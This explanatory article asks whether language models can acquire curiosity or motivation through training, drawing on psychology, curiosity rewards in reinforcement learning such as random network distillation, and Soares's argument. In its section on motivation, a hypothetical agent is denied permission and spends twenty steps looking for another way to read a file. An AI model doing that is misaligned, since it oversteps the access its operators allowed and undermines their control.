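# Whether language models can develop motivation and curiosity through training, and whether such drives level off

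## What would it mean for a language model to have motivation or curiosity?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. So do agents, which are programs that let the model's output trigger actions, such as running a command or opening a file, and add the results to the model's input. While pursuing a goal, an agent may gather more information than the goal seems to need. Some researchers describe such behaviour as curiosity or motivation and hold that training can produce it. Others attribute it to imitation of human writing, chance in how the software picks words, or a learned way of earning reward. Researchers also disagree about whether such a drive, if it exists, keeps growing or levels off as training continues.

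In the example used throughout this section, a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in a web shop's code, where a function computes the wrong delivery date. One of the files, legacy_7.dat, is not explained in any documentation and has no visible link to the function. The agent opens and reads it before fixing the bug. The question is whether it did so out of curiosity.

### How a language model is made

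Developers begin with pretraining, in which they feed the network an enormous body of text. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Doing this well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, points out that continuing a story about two rival colleagues takes some model of what each wants. A pretrained network has therefore already learned to write convincing curious characters before anyone trains it to do a job.

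In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on example conversations and worked tasks that show the replies they want. The model is still learning to imitate text, but the texts are narrower in range and show better behavior.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces several replies to the same request and people say which they prefer. A second network learns to predict those preferences, and the algorithm then makes the replies that this network scores highly more likely. If the raters like an inquisitive tone, the model will acquire one.

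Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces raters' preferences with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem matches the reference answer or a repaired program passes its tests. In its basic form, RLVR checks only the outcome. A model would then develop a habit of opening files like legacy_7.dat if runs that open them tend to pass more often. It could also develop the habit by accident, because the update strengthens the useless steps of a successful run along with the useful ones.

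After developers release a model, its weights normally stay fixed. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, give the example of a model whose weights were frozen before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. Without outside sources, it will keep naming France as the reigning champions. A model can still pick up information within a session, because its input affects what it writes next. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it does not change the weights.

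### What psychologists mean by the words

Motivation is whatever starts, directs and sustains behaviour towards a goal. Psychologists commonly describe it by direction (which outcome), intensity (how much effort) and persistence (for how long, and past which obstacles). All three can describe an agent's behaviour without any claim about feelings. An agent that opens a file once shows direction at most. If the system denied it permission and it spent twenty steps looking for another way to read the file, it would also show intensity and persistence.

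The usual distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation comes from the psychologists Ryan and Deci. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) reports that people are intrinsically motivated when they do something because the activity itself is satisfying, and extrinsically motivated when they do it for a separate outcome. Curiosity is a form of intrinsic motivation. Oudeyer and colleagues warn that the distinction can become circular, and they prefer a definition that starts from measurable properties of the thing being explored.

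In the 1950s some psychologists proposed a drive to explore, modeled on hunger. Robert White objected in 1959 that hunger responds to a bodily deficit, which eating removes, while exploration makes up for no such deficit. Daniel Berlyne kept the idea of a drive but proposed that novelty, surprise, complexity, ambiguity and incongruity set it off. In each case, a person or animal compares what it perceives with what it expected, or one part of a scene with another, and the comparison leaves it uncertain or in conflict. Berlyne also observed that the most rewarding situations fall between the familiar and the completely new.

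Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when someone notices a gap between what they know and what they want to know. This theory explains why curiosity is intense, why it passes, and why getting the answer often disappoints. It explains less well why people and animals do things that increase their uncertainty, a weakness Oudeyer and colleagues note in gap theories generally.

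Berlyne's account would explain curiosity about legacy_7.dat by how odd the file is among its neighbours, while Loewenstein's would require the agent to represent in some way that it doesn't know what the file contains. Both accounts make curiosity relative to what the explorer already knows, and Berlyne said explicitly that the properties he described could be expressed in terms of information theory. This later allowed engineers to compute a stand-in for curiosity and use it as a reward.

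### Four claims inside one sentence

"The model is curious" can mean that it describes itself as curious, that it behaves as if it were curious, that it has a mechanism that selects actions based on what it can learn from them, or that it values information for its own sake. Each claim needs different evidence, and evidence for the weaker claims does not establish the stronger ones, even when combined.

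An agent can claim curiosity just by writing that it was curious what the file contained. Its training text is full of people who explain themselves this way, and models borrow even descriptions that don't fit them. In an example from the essay by Marks and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology" when asked why humans crave sugar, and nobody concludes from this that it has a body. Developers can also train a model to be curious deliberately. The RLHF Book's lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) describes post-training that trains traits, values and manner into the weights, and adds that the public literature had barely explored the practice by mid-2026. Outsiders therefore often cannot know whether developers specified that a model should express curiosity. Such reports become interesting when they predict something else, for instance if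 the models that express more interest in unexplained files also open more of them.

A single opened file doesn't establish a disposition. The software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so over a hundred runs the agent will probably open legacy_7.dat a few times by chance. An agent with a disposition to investigate would open unexplained files more often than explained ones of equal relevance, across many code bases and wordings of the request. Even then, the cause could be instrumental. Coding assistants look through a code base because this helps them do what the user asked, as Marks and colleagues note, and an unexplained file might contain the bug.

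The claim about a mechanism is that the system contains an estimate of how much the agent would learn from opening the file, and that this estimate affects whether the agent opens it. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) would reserve the word "curious" for systems that meet a short list of requirements, including this one. The paper also suggests a test, which is to offer the agent several actions that are about equally useful for the task and see whether it takes the most informative one, then remove the internal signal thought to drive that choice and see whether the preference disappears. In the web shop, one could add a second mystery file that duplicates something the agent has already read. An agent with the right mechanism would open legacy_7.dat and skip the duplicate.

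The removal step is hard in a language model because the signal, if it exists at all, would lie somewhere among billions of weights. In a system that engineers assembled from separate components, they can find the signal and switch it off. Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that until someone runs the tests on language models, we should say that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in them, which is a weaker claim than saying they have none. That seems to me the right standard for claims on either side, since neither fluent talk about wanting to know nor an argument from the architecture settles whether a model is curious.

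The strongest claim is that the agent values information for its own sake, and animal research has a clean way to test this. Oudeyer and colleagues describe monkeys that had an even chance of a large or a small reward and could choose between two cues before it arrived. One cue revealed which reward was coming and the other revealed nothing, but the choice had no effect on the reward itself. The monkeys came to prefer the informative cue, and in a later experiment they kept choosing it even when they got a little less juice for doing so. Humans behave similarly. *The demand for and avoidance of information* lists several experiments in which people make real sacrifices to learn things of no practical use to them. Marvin and Shohamy (2016) describe the underlying idea as information being rewarding in itself. The equivalent for the agent would be to give up part of its score to open legacy_7.dat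 after learning that the file has no bearing on the bug or on any later task.

An agent can seek information without valuing it for its own sake. An argument on the LessWrong page *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* describes a hypothetical network that has trained across many simulated worlds and learned to explore exactly as much as is useful. It would look curious to a casual observer and would choose actions to gain information, but it would place no intrinsic value on that information. It would leave a file unopened whenever opening it could not help it achieve its goals.

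A model's willingness to give up points for something is also not enough to show motivation or curiosity. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) describes models that could consult an expert in exchange for a score penalty. Three models kept consulting even when doing so was certain to lower their score. Poor arithmetic probably doesn't explain this, since all seven models in the study picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. But when the prompt stated the expected score from consulting, going from no penalty to a small one made all seven ask for help more often, by 0.7 to 12 percentage points. Valuing help would not usually make a model seek more of it because a penalty had been added. The mention of a penalty may instead act as a cue that help is worth having, so an experiment on legacy_7.dat would have to vary the penalty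 and the file's usefulness separately.

### The functional view, and the actor who never leaves the stage

Many researchers sidestep the question of inner experience. *The Missing Drive*, a paper at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), starts from the psychologist Teresa Amabile's theory that creative work needs skill in a domain, creative ways of thinking, and intrinsic motivation. The paper's proposal is to ask which mechanisms in a language model do the job that motivation does in a person, and it names candidates for five parts of that job:

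- creative intent, from personas and instructions in the prompt
- persistence, from structured methods for creative work
- social motivation, from several models deliberating together
- intrinsic reward, from training objectives that favour creativity
- freedom from outside pressure, which RLHF tends to take away

The last item is the most provocative. Amabile's theory predicts that extrinsic pressure suppresses creativity, and on this reading the training stage that makes a model agreeable also creates such pressure. The paper offers experimental evidence for three of the five items.

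*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the same functional approach with less theory, and compares what models report about their motivation with what they choose and how they perform. The philosopher David Chalmers offers terms for this approach in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. His "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" let us discuss what a system seems to aim at without first deciding whether it has a mind.

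A functional definition can be too broad. If a sentence in the prompt counts as creative intent, then an agent whose instructions read "you are endlessly curious" has motivation while that sentence stays there. Some evidence suggests that such sentences have less effect than one would expect. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that a language model given an explicit description of human psychological drivers still failed to come up with the kinds of tasks associated with those drivers in people. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) also objects to defining motivation by reward, because an agent that earns a bonus for visiting new territory has an incentive, which only approximates interest in the task. That is a fair objection to the word "motivation", but it matters less if one only wants to predict whether the agent will open the file.

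The older objection is that a language model plays a part. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a dialogue agent produces whatever the character in its prompt would plausibly say, and that there is no further agent with its own goals behind the characters. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which the model does not commit to an object at the start. If its final answer is regenerated, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Similarly, an agent that explains why it opened legacy_7.dat may be making up a reason that suits the character, rather than reporting one it had when it opened the file.

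The objection has two limits. Those who raise it concede that the difference between acting for oneself and playing someone who does starts to look moot once the role-play has real effects, since a model that opens the file in character has still opened it. They were also writing about base models, those fresh from pretraining, and fine-tuned models may hold a role more firmly. Marks and colleagues think of post-training as refining one character, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the product behaves, although they are unsure how complete this picture is. If they are right, curiosity could be a stable trait of the Assistant and still have come from human characters in the training text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) offers one test for whether a model has a stable aim at all, which is whether its outputs are steady enough that promoting a goal best explains them.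 It judged the evidence from how models of the time behaved in games to be suggestive but not decisive.

Researchers can partly measure how deeply a model takes on a role. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures and used probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to test whether it represented a statement as true. On their scale, 0 was the average false statement and 1 the average true one. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on in-character answers raised the score of the figures' outdated beliefs by only 0.05, even though the model stayed in character almost perfectly. A fuller character training raised it by 0.124, and the model then defended those beliefs against a challenge 62% of the time, compared with 14%. These results concern belief, not drives, and the probes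 may pick up something other than belief. But they suggest that "it is only playing a role" covers a range of cases, and that where a model falls in that range depends on the kind of training.

### Three things that could level off

A claim that curiosity plateaus is empty until it says what stops rising.

Some training methods give an agent a bonus for novelty, surprise or progress in prediction, and a language model's "curiosity" might refer to this reward. Once the files an agent explores have become predictable, the bonus shrinks towards nothing, but the habit of exploring that it built may or may not survive.

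A language model can be curious even if its policy, the rule by which it picks its next token or action, has little variety. Researchers measure this variety with policy entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many options and low when it concentrates it on one. An even split between opening a file and ignoring it has an entropy of 1 bit, while a split of 99 to 1 has about 0.08. An agent that opens every unexplained file has almost no variety in this respect but would look extremely inquisitive.

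"Leveling off" could also refer to learning after release. In that sense a model is level from the first day, because ordinary use does not change its weights. The agent can use what it read in legacy_7.dat for the rest of the session, but tomorrow's session starts without it unless some program saved notes. Reinforcement learning does change weights, but Amayuelas and colleagues point out that it normally does so across training episodes and before deployment, so it does not respond to what the agent has just seen. They count improvement as part of curiosity only if it outlasts the model's immediate input. A released model can therefore have a strong, constant tendency to open strange files without retaining anything from them after the session.

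## How is curiosity built into reinforcement-learning agents?

Engineers have built curiosity into robots and game-playing agents since the early 1990s. They compute a number that stands for novelty, surprise or learning and give it to the agent as a reward, so training strengthens behaviour that raises the number. Much of the research concerns which number to use, because several obvious choices produce an agent that spends its time on things it can't learn from.

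### Why the task reward is often not enough

A reinforcement-learning agent starts by acting more or less at random and can improve only once some of its actions lead to a reward. This works as long as random actions occasionally produce one.

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, random actions almost never lead to a reward. The player has to cross rooms full of traps, collect keys and open doors, and even under perfect play the rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a randomly acting agent finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and gets out of that room once every few million. Until the agent finds a reward, the algorithm has no rewarded actions to reinforce.

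A programmer could add small rewards along the way, say for approaching the ladder that leads to the key, but someone would have to design these anew for every game. The alternative is to reward exploration itself. At each step, the agent then receives

r = r_task + β × r_intrinsic

where r_task is the ordinary reward (usually zero in such games), r_intrinsic is the curiosity reward, and β is a weight that the designers choose. If β is zero, the agent has no curiosity reward at all, and if β is very large, the task hardly matters. For Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues gave the game's reward a weight of 2 and the intrinsic reward a weight of 1, which makes β one half. Other experiments have used one hundredth. These values aren't comparable with each other, since the size of the intrinsic reward depends on how one computes it.

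Schmidhuber (2010) lists four parts that a curious agent of this kind needs: a model that predicts what will happen, an algorithm that improves the model, a reward that measures the improvement, and a separate learner that turns this reward into behaviour. As the model gets better at predicting what happens in one place, that place yields less reward, and the learner has to find another.

### Surprise and the noisy television

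The simplest intrinsic reward is surprise. The model assigns a probability p to what the agent observes next, given what it saw before and the action it took, and the reward is

surprise = −log p(observation)

Surprise is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An observation with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with probability 1/1000 carries about 10. Agents that see images usually measure surprise as the squared distance between the predicted and actual observations, which is the same measure under a simple assumption about how prediction errors are distributed.

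In 1990, the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for the errors of its predictive model. His *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) described the effect he had hoped for, in which the agent gets "bored" with whatever it can already predict and turns to what it can't. He also pointed out a problem with random parts of the environment, where the model keeps making errors and the agent keeps collecting reward, even though the model will never improve.

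An agent that seeks surprise will keep watching a television that shows static, because the next frame is always unpredictable. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. A coin that the agent can flip repeatedly has the same effect.

The environment doesn't need to be truly random for this to happen. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The leaves obey physics, but the agent cannot predict where each one will be, so its prediction error stays high. Almost anything can be as unpredictable as noise to a model that is too small or lacks some information.

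### Rewarding progress instead of error

Schmidhuber's 1991 answer was to define curiosity as the desire to improve a predictor. The agent should receive a reward when its predictions get better, however bad they still are. In its modern form, the reward compares the model's prediction of the same observation after and before learning from it:

learning progress = log p_after(observation) − log p_before(observation)

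An example with three screens shows how this differs from surprise. Each screen displays either a red or a blue picture. The first nearly always shows red, and the agent already knows this, giving red a probability of 0.99. The second shows blue nine times out of ten, but the agent hasn't learned this yet. It gives blue a probability of 0.5, which rises to 0.9 after some study. The third switches at random, so the agent's prediction stays at 0.5 however long it watches. Suppose the first screen shows red and the other two show blue.

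| Screen | Probability before study | Probability after study | Surprise at first (bits) | Learning progress (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Pure noise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for surprise at first gets 1 bit from both the second screen and the third, which shows only noise. After some study, blue on the second screen carries only 0.15 bits, so the agent gets more reward from watching the noise. An agent rewarded for learning progress gets nothing from the noise and 0.85 bits from the second screen, which it can learn to predict.

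Schmidhuber tested the idea in a small artificial world with 100 states, which responded to the agent's actions partly at random and partly by fixed rules. One network predicted the world's responses, and a second estimated how reliable those predictions were. The agent's reward was the change in estimated reliability plus any external reward. The error on the predictable responses fell up to ten times faster than with random search, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where its predictions could still improve. The world was tiny and random search is a weak baseline, but the experiment included the kind of noise that makes a surprise-seeking agent fail.

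Roboticists later applied the idea to a physical robot. Oudeyer and colleagues describe the Playground Experiment by Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, in which a four-legged robot sat on an infant's play mat with a toy elephant to bite, a hanging toy to hit with its leg, and an "adult" robot that imitated its sounds. One part of the software predicted the effects of the robot's movements. Another tracked how fast the prediction errors were falling for different kinds of movement and situation, and the robot mostly chose the kinds where errors had recently fallen fastest. After a phase of random movement, the robot typically began to act on the objects, and then settled on actions that suited particular objects. Nobody had programmed this order, and it sometimes differed between runs with identical settings.

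Rewarding learning progress would produce the preference for moderate novelty that psychologists have observed in people. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that activities that are too easy or too hard yield no progress, so the agent settles on intermediate difficulty without measuring it. They also propose that human brains may reward learning progress. The robot experiments support this only indirectly, since they show that such a mechanism can produce infant-like stages but not whether infants have it.

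Measuring learning progress takes a lot of computation, because the software has to repeatedly update the model and test it again while the agent is exploring. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no computationally feasible way to do this was known, which is why most of the well-known experiments of those years used methods that needed less computation.

### Information gain

A more principled measure asks how much an observation changes what the agent believes about its world. The agent begins with a set of hypotheses h, each with a prior probability p(h). After an observation, Bayes' rule gives each hypothesis a new, posterior probability p(h | observation). The reward is the distance between the two sets of probabilities:

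information gain = Σ p(h | observation) × log [ p(h | observation) / p(h) ]

Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses about the learnable screen equally likely: "blue nine times in ten" and "red nine times in ten". A single blue picture raises the probability of the first from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers that of the second to 0.1. The formula then gives 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. The picture's total surprise was 1 bit. The other 0.47 bits are noise, the average surprise that would remain even for someone who knew exactly how the screen worked. On the random screen, the whole bit is noise.

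Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* that this split holds in general for an ideal predictor. Expected surprise equals expected information gain plus the randomness that remains once the agent knows the rules. Learning never reduces the second term, so an agent rewarded for surprise can keep earning reward from noise, which is the noisy-television problem.

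Elmoznino and colleagues treat information gain as the ideal curiosity reward, since an agent that maximises it learns how its environment works as fast as possible. It is also the hardest to compute, because the agent needs an explicit list of the ways its environment might work and has to update the probability of each. This is usually infeasible in environments as complex as a video game.

### Counting visits and imitating a random network

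Counting the agent's visits to each state takes much less computation and needs no predictor or beliefs. If the agent has been in state s a total of n(s) times, the bonus can be 1/n(s) or 1/√n(s), so the hundredth visit earns 0.01 or 0.1 of the bonus for the first. This works in a maze with a few hundred squares, but it breaks down when the agent sees images, because it rarely sees exactly the same image twice and so almost every state looks new. Researchers have replaced plain counts with "pseudo-counts", which partly count visits to similar states. Static is still a problem for these methods too, because each frame of it is a state the agent has never visited.

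Random network distillation, or RND, is an indirect way to get something like a count from images. Burda and colleagues use two neural networks. The first, called the target, has random weights that never change, and it turns each image x into a list of numbers f(x) that means nothing in particular. The second, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers on the images that the agent has seen. The reward is the predictor's error:

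r_intrinsic = ‖ predictor(x) − f(x) ‖²

The predictor's error is small for images like those it has trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones. To check this, the team trained a predictor on handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying share of another digit. Its error on new examples of the other digit was smaller when it had trained on more examples of that digit.

Burda and colleagues report that ordinary training didn't find a predictor that copies the target perfectly in the digit test. They accept that such a predictor exists in principle, and an agent using it would find nothing new anywhere.

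"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" (RND) lists four reasons why a predictor can be wrong: it has seen too few similar examples, the thing it predicts is random, it lacks information or capacity, or training has failed to find a good solution. Only the first is a reason to explore. RND removes the second and third by design, because the agent doesn't have to guess the next frame. The target's output depends only on the current image, and the predictor is able to represent it. Still, a television that kept showing unfamiliar images could presumably keep the agent watching for a long time.

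### Finding a vest in nine rooms

Pathak and colleagues kept surprise as the reward but changed what the agent predicts. Their system first trains a network to infer from two successive images which action the agent took between them. This only requires representing things the agent's actions affect, so training doesn't push the network to represent leaves or static. A second network predicts how this representation will change after an action, and its error is the curiosity reward.

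They tested the system in a nine-room 3D maze based on the shooter game Doom. The agent received a reward of 1 if it found a vest and nothing otherwise, and each attempt ended after 2,100 steps. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, a standard learning algorithm never learned to reach it, while the same algorithm with the curiosity reward succeeded every time by the end of training. Another method, which rewarded information gain, averaged a 46% success rate, but that figure came from a different team's experiments and used a different base algorithm.

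From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded completely in 66% of runs. Each setting had only three runs, so this presumably means two out of three, which is very few runs to base a percentage on. The comparison with the standard algorithm, which lacks curiosity and again never succeeded, is more convincing.

The researchers also covered 40% of the agent's view with static. The curious agent still solved the maze from 270 steps away. An agent that tried to predict raw pixels had solved the same maze without the static, but did much worse with it. When the researchers replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, none of the agents reached the vest, so the reward had to depend on what the agent could and couldn't predict.

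In a second experiment, an agent played Super Mario Bros. with only the curiosity reward and none from the game. It learned to get through more than 30% of the first level and to kill or dodge enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest it learned to deal with enemies because dying early kept it from seeing new parts of the level. A pit at 38% of the level stopped the agent, because crossing it takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

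### Fifty-four environments without a score

The two papers on Mario and Montezuma's Revenge share most of their authors with a broader study, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained agents on surprise alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks and a version of Pong in which curious agents controlled both paddles. The agents never received the game's score or the signal that a game had ended. The researchers hid the end signal because it can reveal the task. In some games, an agent that earns a point for every moment it stays alive will get a high score.

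The curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games when they used the better of two ways of describing the images. That is a low bar, but the agents had no information about what scored points. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, hitting bricks creates new and complicated patterns, while losing brings back the full wall that the agent has seen many times. The agent therefore saw more that was new by staying alive and scoring. The Mario agent discovered 11 levels when 2,048 copies of the game ran in parallel. The two Pong players kept up rallies so long that the game software broke.

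Burda and colleagues think game designers lead human players from one new thing to the next, so the actions that earn a novelty reward often raise the score too. Where they don't, curiosity doesn't help, and in a few games the curious agent did worse than one that acted at random.

The study also tested the noisy television problem. In a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the far end, an agent without curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still reached the goal after much longer training. The method of Pathak and colleagues didn't prevent this because it filters out things the agent can't affect, and the agent could change the channel.

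### Random network distillation on Montezuma's Revenge

RND finally made headway on Montezuma's Revenge. Agents trained only on the RND bonus, without the game's reward, consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. Burda and colleagues then combined the bonus with the game's reward and tested it in six games where rewards are hard to find. They compared it with the same learning algorithm without any bonus and with one that had a bonus for surprise about the next frame. The scores are averages at the end of training.

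| Game | RND | No bonus | Surprise bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

RND was, to the team's knowledge, the first method to beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. It needed nearly two billion frames of play in a typical run, and it stayed far below human level in half of the games.

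In Montezuma's Revenge, the surprise-seeking agent scored 400, much less than an agent with no curiosity. To prevent the agent from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, the experimenters had made the game randomly repeat its previous action a quarter of the time. An agent at the border between two rooms therefore couldn't predict which one it would be in a moment later. It kept crossing back and forth because it was rewarded for the surprise, as it might keep watching a television that showed random images.

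RND struggles with long-term planning. The first level has six doors but only four keys, and the player needs two of those keys for the last two doors. To finish, the player has to leave some earlier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them, which the RND agent rarely did. Burda and colleagues conclude that their bonus handles local exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not decisions that must be coordinated over a long stretch of play.

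### Where these methods stand now

RND has become a standard component. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) used it, with most of the settings from 2018, for an agent that could explore Montezuma's Revenge, although RND was not the subject of the study.

Measuring learning progress with little compute is still an open problem. In 2026, Elmoznino and colleagues at Google described automated data selection as a significant challenge and looked for a way to avoid repeated model updates. A sequence model that learns in context doesn't need these updates. One could have it predict what follows from the agent's history, with and without a given observation, and reward the agent for the difference in how well it predicts.

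They prove that in general environments, where each state depends on the one before, no reward computed from a finite number of such predictions always equals information gain. The reward just described fails partly because an observation can help predict the next one merely because the two are connected, without teaching the agent anything about how the world works. If the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state, as when a scientist picks the next experiment from a list, several such rewards approximate learning progress, and one comes arbitrarily close to information gain over long sequences. Small controlled experiments support these results. The sequence models in this work are predictors trained on the environments being studied, not chatbots, but other researchers have begun to add intrinsic rewards to the training of language models.

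### What the designers wrote

The designers of all these systems wrote curiosity into the reward, but they did not specify the behaviour that resulted. The Mario agent learned to avoid enemies without being told to. The RND agent, once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suspect that such dangerous moments remained rare in its experience and so stayed novel. A short formula can thus produce a broad tendency to explore, along with habits that serve it, such as staying alive.

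It is less clear whether the trained agent is curious in the stricter sense of having an internal estimate of what it could learn that guides its choices. The software computes the bonus during training, and the finished policy can run without it. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on Mario's first level and ran it on two others with no further training. On the third level it covered an average distance of 319, against 12 for an agent trained on that level from scratch. On the second, which looks different because it is set at night, it covered 32, against 400 for an agent trained there from scratch. The agent seems to have learned skills for moving through familiar kinds of scenes more than a general wish to find out what is there.

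Unlike the training of these agents, neither pretraining nor the basic form of RLVR includes a reward term for novelty, surprise or learning progress. A language model that seeks information after only these stages must therefore have acquired the tendency without such a term.

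## Can curiosity arise in training that never rewards it?

Agents trained only on task reward can learn to seek information. Experimenters have seen this in simple gambling games and, since late 2025, in language models. There is much less evidence on whether agents could also come to value information for its own sake without being rewarded for it.

When information helps an agent earn its ordinary reward, as it often does, training on that reward strengthens information-seeking. The agent may explore only as a means to reward, in which case it has no reason to continue once there is nothing left to gain. But if exploring was useful throughout training, the habit might persist even where it brings no reward. People often explain human curiosity this way. Ancestors who investigated their surroundings presumably left more descendants, and we now read about distant galaxies even though this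 doesn't help us have more children.

### Two slot machines

A small example shows how task reward alone can favour exploring. An agent can pull one of two slot machines, or arms. Arm A always pays 0.5. Arm B has a 0.4 probability of being a machine that always pays 1, and a 0.6 probability of being one that always pays 0. The agent knows these odds but not which kind of B it faces, and one pull of B will reveal this.

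With only one pull, the agent should choose A, because B pays 0.4 on average. With N pulls, staying with A earns 0.5 × N. If the agent tries B first, it expects 0.4 from that pull. It then stays with B if B is the good kind and goes back to A if it isn't, so each later pull earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average. The total is

0.4 + 0.7 × (N − 1)

This comes to 1.1 for two pulls, compared with 1.0 for staying with A, and 6.7 for ten pulls, compared with 5. Trying B lowers the expected reward by 0.1 on the first pull and raises it by 0.2 on every later pull. The reward has no term for novelty or learning, yet the best strategy for any game longer than one pull starts by trying B.

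By the same arithmetic, the agent should stop exploring after one pull of B, because there is nothing more to find out, and should not explore on the last pull of a game, because it can't use what it learns. One can therefore test for curiosity by offering the agent a single pull and making clear that no other will follow. An agent that explores only to earn more reward later will take A, while one that values finding out about B at more than 0.1 will take B, much as the monkeys in the cue experiments gave up a little juice for information they couldn't use.

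The result could be misread, because the agent might pull B out of ignorance. If every game in training had ten pulls, trying B first always worked, so the agent may never have learned that the number of pulls matters. The experimenter also has to check that the agent takes the length of the game into account in its other choices.

### Soares's argument and the replies to it

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, often meets people who assume that an AI must be curious because otherwise it couldn't learn. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, he answers that they confuse three things: behaviours that help in figuring out the world, the drive that evolution used to produce those behaviours in us, and curiosity as something we enjoy and care about for its own sake.

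Soares accepts that a capable AI needs curious behaviours, which probably include noticing surprises and working on them until it can explain them. But he denies that it must therefore value curiosity as an end in itself, and he makes the same point about survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee has to avoid trucks, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is wrecked. It can work this out from its goal, without fearing death.

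Soares suspects that AIs won't value curiosity as we do, but he doesn't claim that they will have nothing like human drives. His argument is about what follows logically, and the example with two arms supports it, since an agent that simply carries out the calculation explores exactly as much as it should.

Drawing on deep reinforcement learning, one commenter treats curiosity as an ability that agents learn end to end, like any other, if it raises their reward. For this, the environment has to contain things the agent couldn't have learned beforehand, but it can't be so unpredictable that learning is useless. The agent also has to remember what it finds, be able to act on it, and last long enough to gain back the reward it gave up by exploring. In the slot-machine example, an agent that forgets the result of pulling B, or has only one pull, gains nothing from trying it.

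The commenter then argues that AIs may need much less curiosity than animals. A kitten plays because nobody can copy an adult cat's hunting skills into its brain, whereas engineers can copy a trained network into every new robot. A fleet of robots that pools its experience could explore without any of them being curious. Each robot would keep acting on one theory of the world until it succeeded or broke down, and the shared network would learn from the results. Networks can also learn from the vast records of human experiments and mistakes without repeating them. This seems especially relevant to language models, which start with much of what people have already discovered through curiosity.

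This reply presents a different perspective but supports Soares, because its ideal agent is the hypothetical network described earlier, which explores only as much as is useful. Another commenter disagrees with him and expects powerful AIs to have curiosity drives unless developers work hard to prevent it. This commenter concedes that a superintelligent planner could reason its way to exploring, but argues that an AI must first become such a planner, and that a drive to explore is a very effective way for it to improve its models and abilities.

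An agent early in training can't calculate what information is worth, so a crude preference for the unfamiliar might be the first useful trait that training produces. But a crude preference also wastes effort, and further training could gradually remove it as the agent gets better at judging when information is worth seeking. Whether the preference develops and lasts depends on how training changes the agent, and arguments about this often wrongly assume that an agent wants whatever its trainers rewarded.

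### Why a training reward need not become the agent's goal

Like the curiosity bonus, the task reward is no longer needed once training ends. What the agent pursues then depends on its weights, and agents with quite different weights can earn the same reward during training.

Suppose training consists only of games with ten pulls. One agent estimates what each plan will earn and tries B because it expects that plan to earn more. Another tends to check anything it hasn't checked yet, and otherwise pulls whichever arm gives the highest reward. Both pull B once, draw the right conclusion from it, and earn 6.7 on average. Because they earn the same, training doesn't favor the agent that calculates. In a game with one pull, however, the agent that tends to check still pulls B and loses 0.1 on average.

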